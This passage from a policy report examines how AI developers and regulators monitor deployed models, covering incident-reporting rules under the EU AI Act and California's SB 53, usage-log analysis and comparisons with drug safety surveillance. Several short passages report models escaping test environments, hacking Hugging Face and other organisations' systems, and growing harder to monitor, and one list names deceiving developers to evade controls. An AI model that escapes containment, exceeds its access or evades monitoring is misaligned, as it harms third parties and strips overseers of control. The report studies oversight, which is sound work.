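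Privacy is the most obvious reason these records stay apart. A conversation about chest pain and a hospital file are both health data, and a company needs a legal basis, such as the patient's consent, to combine them. Contracts are another reason. OpenAI's standard practice has been to delete records of API traffic after 30 days, and it lets some business customers choose to have nothing stored. Hospitals and banks often insist on such terms, so the developer keeps the least evidence about some of the most sensitive uses. If anyone can download the model, its developer may have no records of its use.

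Even organisations willing to share their records would struggle to match them. A hospital form has a space for the patient's medicines but not for any chatbot the patient consulted. The patient might remember the app's name, but probably not which model it ran on that week. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, gives the European Commission's view that warning signs of an incident are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost" by the time a company hears about it. The Commission therefore wants developers to keep records continuously, before anything goes wrong.

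### What developers learn from usage records

Developers can study conversations on their own services without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. The system discards groups that come from too few people, and staff see only the titles and sizes of the rest. Anthropic has used this method to find networks of accounts that were misusing Claude together, which no single conversation would have revealed.

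Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also discards rare events, including dangerous ones. If three people in a month received dangerous advice about the same drug, their conversations might never appear in the results. A developer therefore needs to search separately for hazards it already knows about.

OpenAI published the results of such a search in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No test before release could have measured how often these risky conversations occur. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those people the chatbot helped or harmed.

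To learn about effects, a developer has to ask people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, combined automated analysis of more than three million conversations with a survey of over 4,000 users. The heaviest users reported more signs of dependence on the chatbot. The maker of a companion chatbot would need this kind of joined record, which the researchers got by asking users rather than by matching databases.

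### Rules for reporting incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The act defines serious incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report.

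| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The report should include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. Under the code, the developer should also provide the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and related near misses. A developer could use these to turn the incident into a new test.

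The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If nobody connects the patient's heart attack with the chatbot, the developer has nothing to report. The code partly addresses this by asking signatories to check police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell the companies that build on their models how to report problems. A biased hiring tool could also count as an incident, since discrimination can breach fundamental-rights law. But someone would first have to compare outcomes for different groups in an employer's records and pass the result to the developer, possibly through a software firm reluctant to disclose it.

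The code's other monitoring measures are looser. It lists methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people to find flaws and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy, but only as examples. A developer that deploys its own model must monitor it in its own products, but the code has no equivalent requirement for a CV ranker built by another company.

#### California

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds of incident:

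- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

One patient's heart attack after bad advice probably fits none of these, and neither does a discriminatory ranking. In a much more unusual case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the EU's code, a cyberattack is reportable even if nobody gets hurt, and OpenAI did notify the EU.

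OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This recommendation seems right, because the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed their own incident-reporting laws. Any weakness in California's definition is therefore worth fixing before other states copy it.

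#### What the public can count

Neither the EU nor California appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report, but it also prevents a hospital considering a model from finding out whether the model was involved in an incident elsewhere.

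For now, the public depends on voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases mostly from the news. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The database is more useful as a list of things to test for. For example, a developer that reads about a chatbot inventing a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug can check whether its own model does the same.

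### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can also find flaws before anyone is hurt. For example, a doctor might notice that a chatbot plays down chest pain when people write in Polish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers handle such reports much worse than software companies handle reports of security holes. The paper proposes a standard form for describing a flaw, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a central body to pass each report to every affected developer. The last proposal matters because models from different companies often share weaknesses. If the doctor reports the problem to only one developer, patients using its competitors' models may stay at risk.

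A good flaw report contains the prompts, the model version and how often the failure occurred, so the developer can reproduce the failure and add it to its tests. Incident reports often lack these details.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, this access is for studying systemic risks, so a researcher interested in caste bias in CV scores would have a weak claim to it.

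The AI Office opened its own reporting channels in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint form, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The recruitment-software firm could use that last channel if the model's developer refused to provide documents it was required to share. But the channel is for alleged breaches of the act. If the developer has followed every rule and its model still marks down applicants for career gaps, the firm may have no breach to report.

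### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. The European Commission had already spent a year in technical talks with developers. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information", but that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

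Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained some of the questions to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Apart from protection against theft, the Commission wanted to know:

- how much access developers give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model once the public has it.

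Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules themselves.

These questions cover most of the steps by which experience could improve a test, but the answers will mainly describe procedures. A developer can truthfully explain how it samples conversations without revealing that the sampling misses half of the dangerous ones. The Commission can check for itself, because the implementing rules on EUR-Lex let it demand access to a model for its own evaluation, including the weights and the same access as the developer's staff. It could, for instance, rerun a developer's test on a sample of recent conversations, if privacy law allowed.

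Further requests concerned the summer's hacks. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had got into three organisations' systems during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

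On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). One dispute is whether the act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during tests. If the exemption applies, a system designed to collect evidence about dangerous models could miss some of the clearest cases because they happened before release.

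### How medicines compare

Drug regulators have decades of experience with products that pass their tests and cause harm later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new medicines, of which 71 (32%) had at least one safety action after approval. The regulator issued 59 safety communications and added 61 boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, and companies withdrew three medicines for safety reasons.

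A third is a high share considering how thoroughly medicines are tested. Before approval, companies usually give a medicine to hundreds or thousands of patients and compare their health with that of other patients. Developers almost never do this with a general-purpose model. Weaker tests of a less predictable product probably leave at least as many problems to find. But the 32% can't serve as an estimate for AI, because it counts regulators' decisions, and a regulator that never looked for problems would make none. Only three of the 222 medicines left the market for safety reasons, so a later discovery rarely means that approval was a mistake.

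Several features of the medicines system make problems easier to find. A medicine's chemical make-up is the same for every patient. Prescriptions and hospital diagnoses use standard codes and are often linked by the same patient number. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the US regulator within 15 days, and the regulator can order new studies or a change to the label.

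The regulator also has Sentinel, a network for searching insurers' and hospitals' records. Each organisation receives the same query, runs it on its own data and sends back the results, so patients' files mostly stay where they are.

AI companies could borrow the last idea. The health company could give each conversation a code that identifies the model version, the instructions and the date. If the patient agrees, the hospital could store the code in the patient's file. A regulator could then ask how many patients with a given version's code had a heart attack within a week, without the developer seeing hospital records or the hospital seeing the conversation. Hospitals would have to change their forms, but they wouldn't need new technology.

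The timescale of medicine monitoring is harder to apply to AI models. For the medicines that had a safety action after approval, the first action typically came 4.2 years later. OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series in about seven months. At that pace, most users would have moved to another model before a system built for medicines found a problem with the first. Monitoring would need to track the product and the type of harm across successive models, and carry each model's record over to the next.

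### Forecast, measure, correct

Pre-deployment tests would be much more useful for outcome-based obligations if developers regularly found out how wrong the tests' predictions were. The developer would publish a numerical forecast before release. Someone would then measure the same quantity in real use, and the developer would use the difference to correct the test before the next release.

Consider again the triage service from the beginning of this report, with its 50,000 urgent conversations. Suppose the developer and the health company had jointly forecast 50 harms, but 150 occurred.

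| | Forecast | Measured | Who can measure it | What to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent conversations answered badly | 2% | 3% | Health company, with clinicians as graders | The developer's test |
| Bad answers that the nurse misses | 5% | 10% | Health company | Staffing or training |
| Harms | 50 | 150 | Hospitals, if they can match patients | The forecast as a whole |

The first two rows show the health company and the developer that the model was 1.5 times as bad as expected and the nurse twice as bad. Without those rows, the company would blame the model and the developer would blame the nurse. The developer can also look through the unexpected failures. If most of them involve, say, patients who mention two illnesses at once, it can add such patients to its test.

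If clinicians graded 2,000 of the urgent conversations and found 60 bad answers, the true rate would be between about 2.3% and 3.8%, enough to show that the forecast was too low. But if the nurse had missed six of the 60, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The health company would need to grade several times as many conversations to conclude much about the nurse.

Regulators can also use an imperfect forecast if they have a record of past errors. OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. If errors of that size were typical, a regulator that wanted a rate below 20 per 100,000 replies could require a forecast below about 7. The margin could shrink as forecasts improved, which would reward developers for better tests. The margin would need to be much larger for behaviors as hard to forecast as calculator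 hacking.

#### Who does any of this now

OpenAI comes closest to this kind of monitoring and reporting. It registered forecasts, compared them with real conversations and traced part of the error to a fault in its software, which it says it has fixed. It also published a forecast of harassing replies before it released GPT-5.5. But OpenAI checks the forecasts itself, and they cover bad replies in ChatGPT, not injuries or other companies' products.

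The Code of Practice has a broadly similar requirement. Before release, a developer must give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. It must update the report if incidents or new findings undermine its tests, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. But the code accepts forecasts such as "moderate", which no number of incidents can clearly prove wrong, so the developer learns little about its test. The AI Office could ask for numbers wherever a developer has them.

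Deployers also do some of this work. Nubank compares versions of its customer-service agent by their outcomes for real customers, and employers in New York City publish impact ratios. No developer appears to have published a forecast of the harm its model would cause people when used in another company's product, and then checked that forecast. Doing so would require a contract under which the deployer reported its results, and perhaps some protection for both companies from having every wrong forecast cited against them in court. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, but courts have yet to decide how much protection that gives.

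### Late, incomplete and hard to interpret

Monitoring finds harm after somebody has suffered it, so it is nearly worthless as a first line of defence against an engineered epidemic. For smaller harms, a developer can limit the damage by releasing a model in stages. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the first million will contain about ten cases and the first billion about 10,000. A developer that pauses to check after the first million can prevent most of the harm, provided that it appears quickly and someone recognises it. Staged release can't help with dependence that takes months to develop, or once people have downloaded the model.

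Under-reporting is a more serious problem for laws that set a limit on harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the typical study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Harm from AI may be even harder to report, because doctors know which medicine a patient took, while a person harmed by an AI product may not know which model it used.

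Reports can also make very different products look alike. In the first example, the triage service caused 50 harms and the general chatbot 6. If nurses reported 10% of the triage service's harms while angry users publicised 80% of the chatbot's, a regulator would receive about five reports on each. If the triage service then trained its nurses to report more, it would appear to have become more dangerous. Regulators can use reports to discover a hazard, but to measure its rate they need to check a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about.

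Even a complete count doesn't show what the model caused. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 900 of a companion chatbot's 10 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and more if it attracts people who are already lonely. The same problem applies to the finding that heavy ChatGPT users reported more dependence, because people inclined to become dependent may also use it most.

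The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known example from medicine. Heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors could learn little about the drug's risk from an individual case. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial found that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 of 1,299 on a placebo.

Deployers can often create their own comparison group. The health company could introduce a new model for a randomly chosen half of its patients and compare hospital admissions between the two halves. But if 1% of patients with urgent symptoms normally suffer serious harm and the new model raises that to 1.2%, the company would need about 43,000 such patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A national health service could reach that number, but a small clinic would have to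 pool its results with others.
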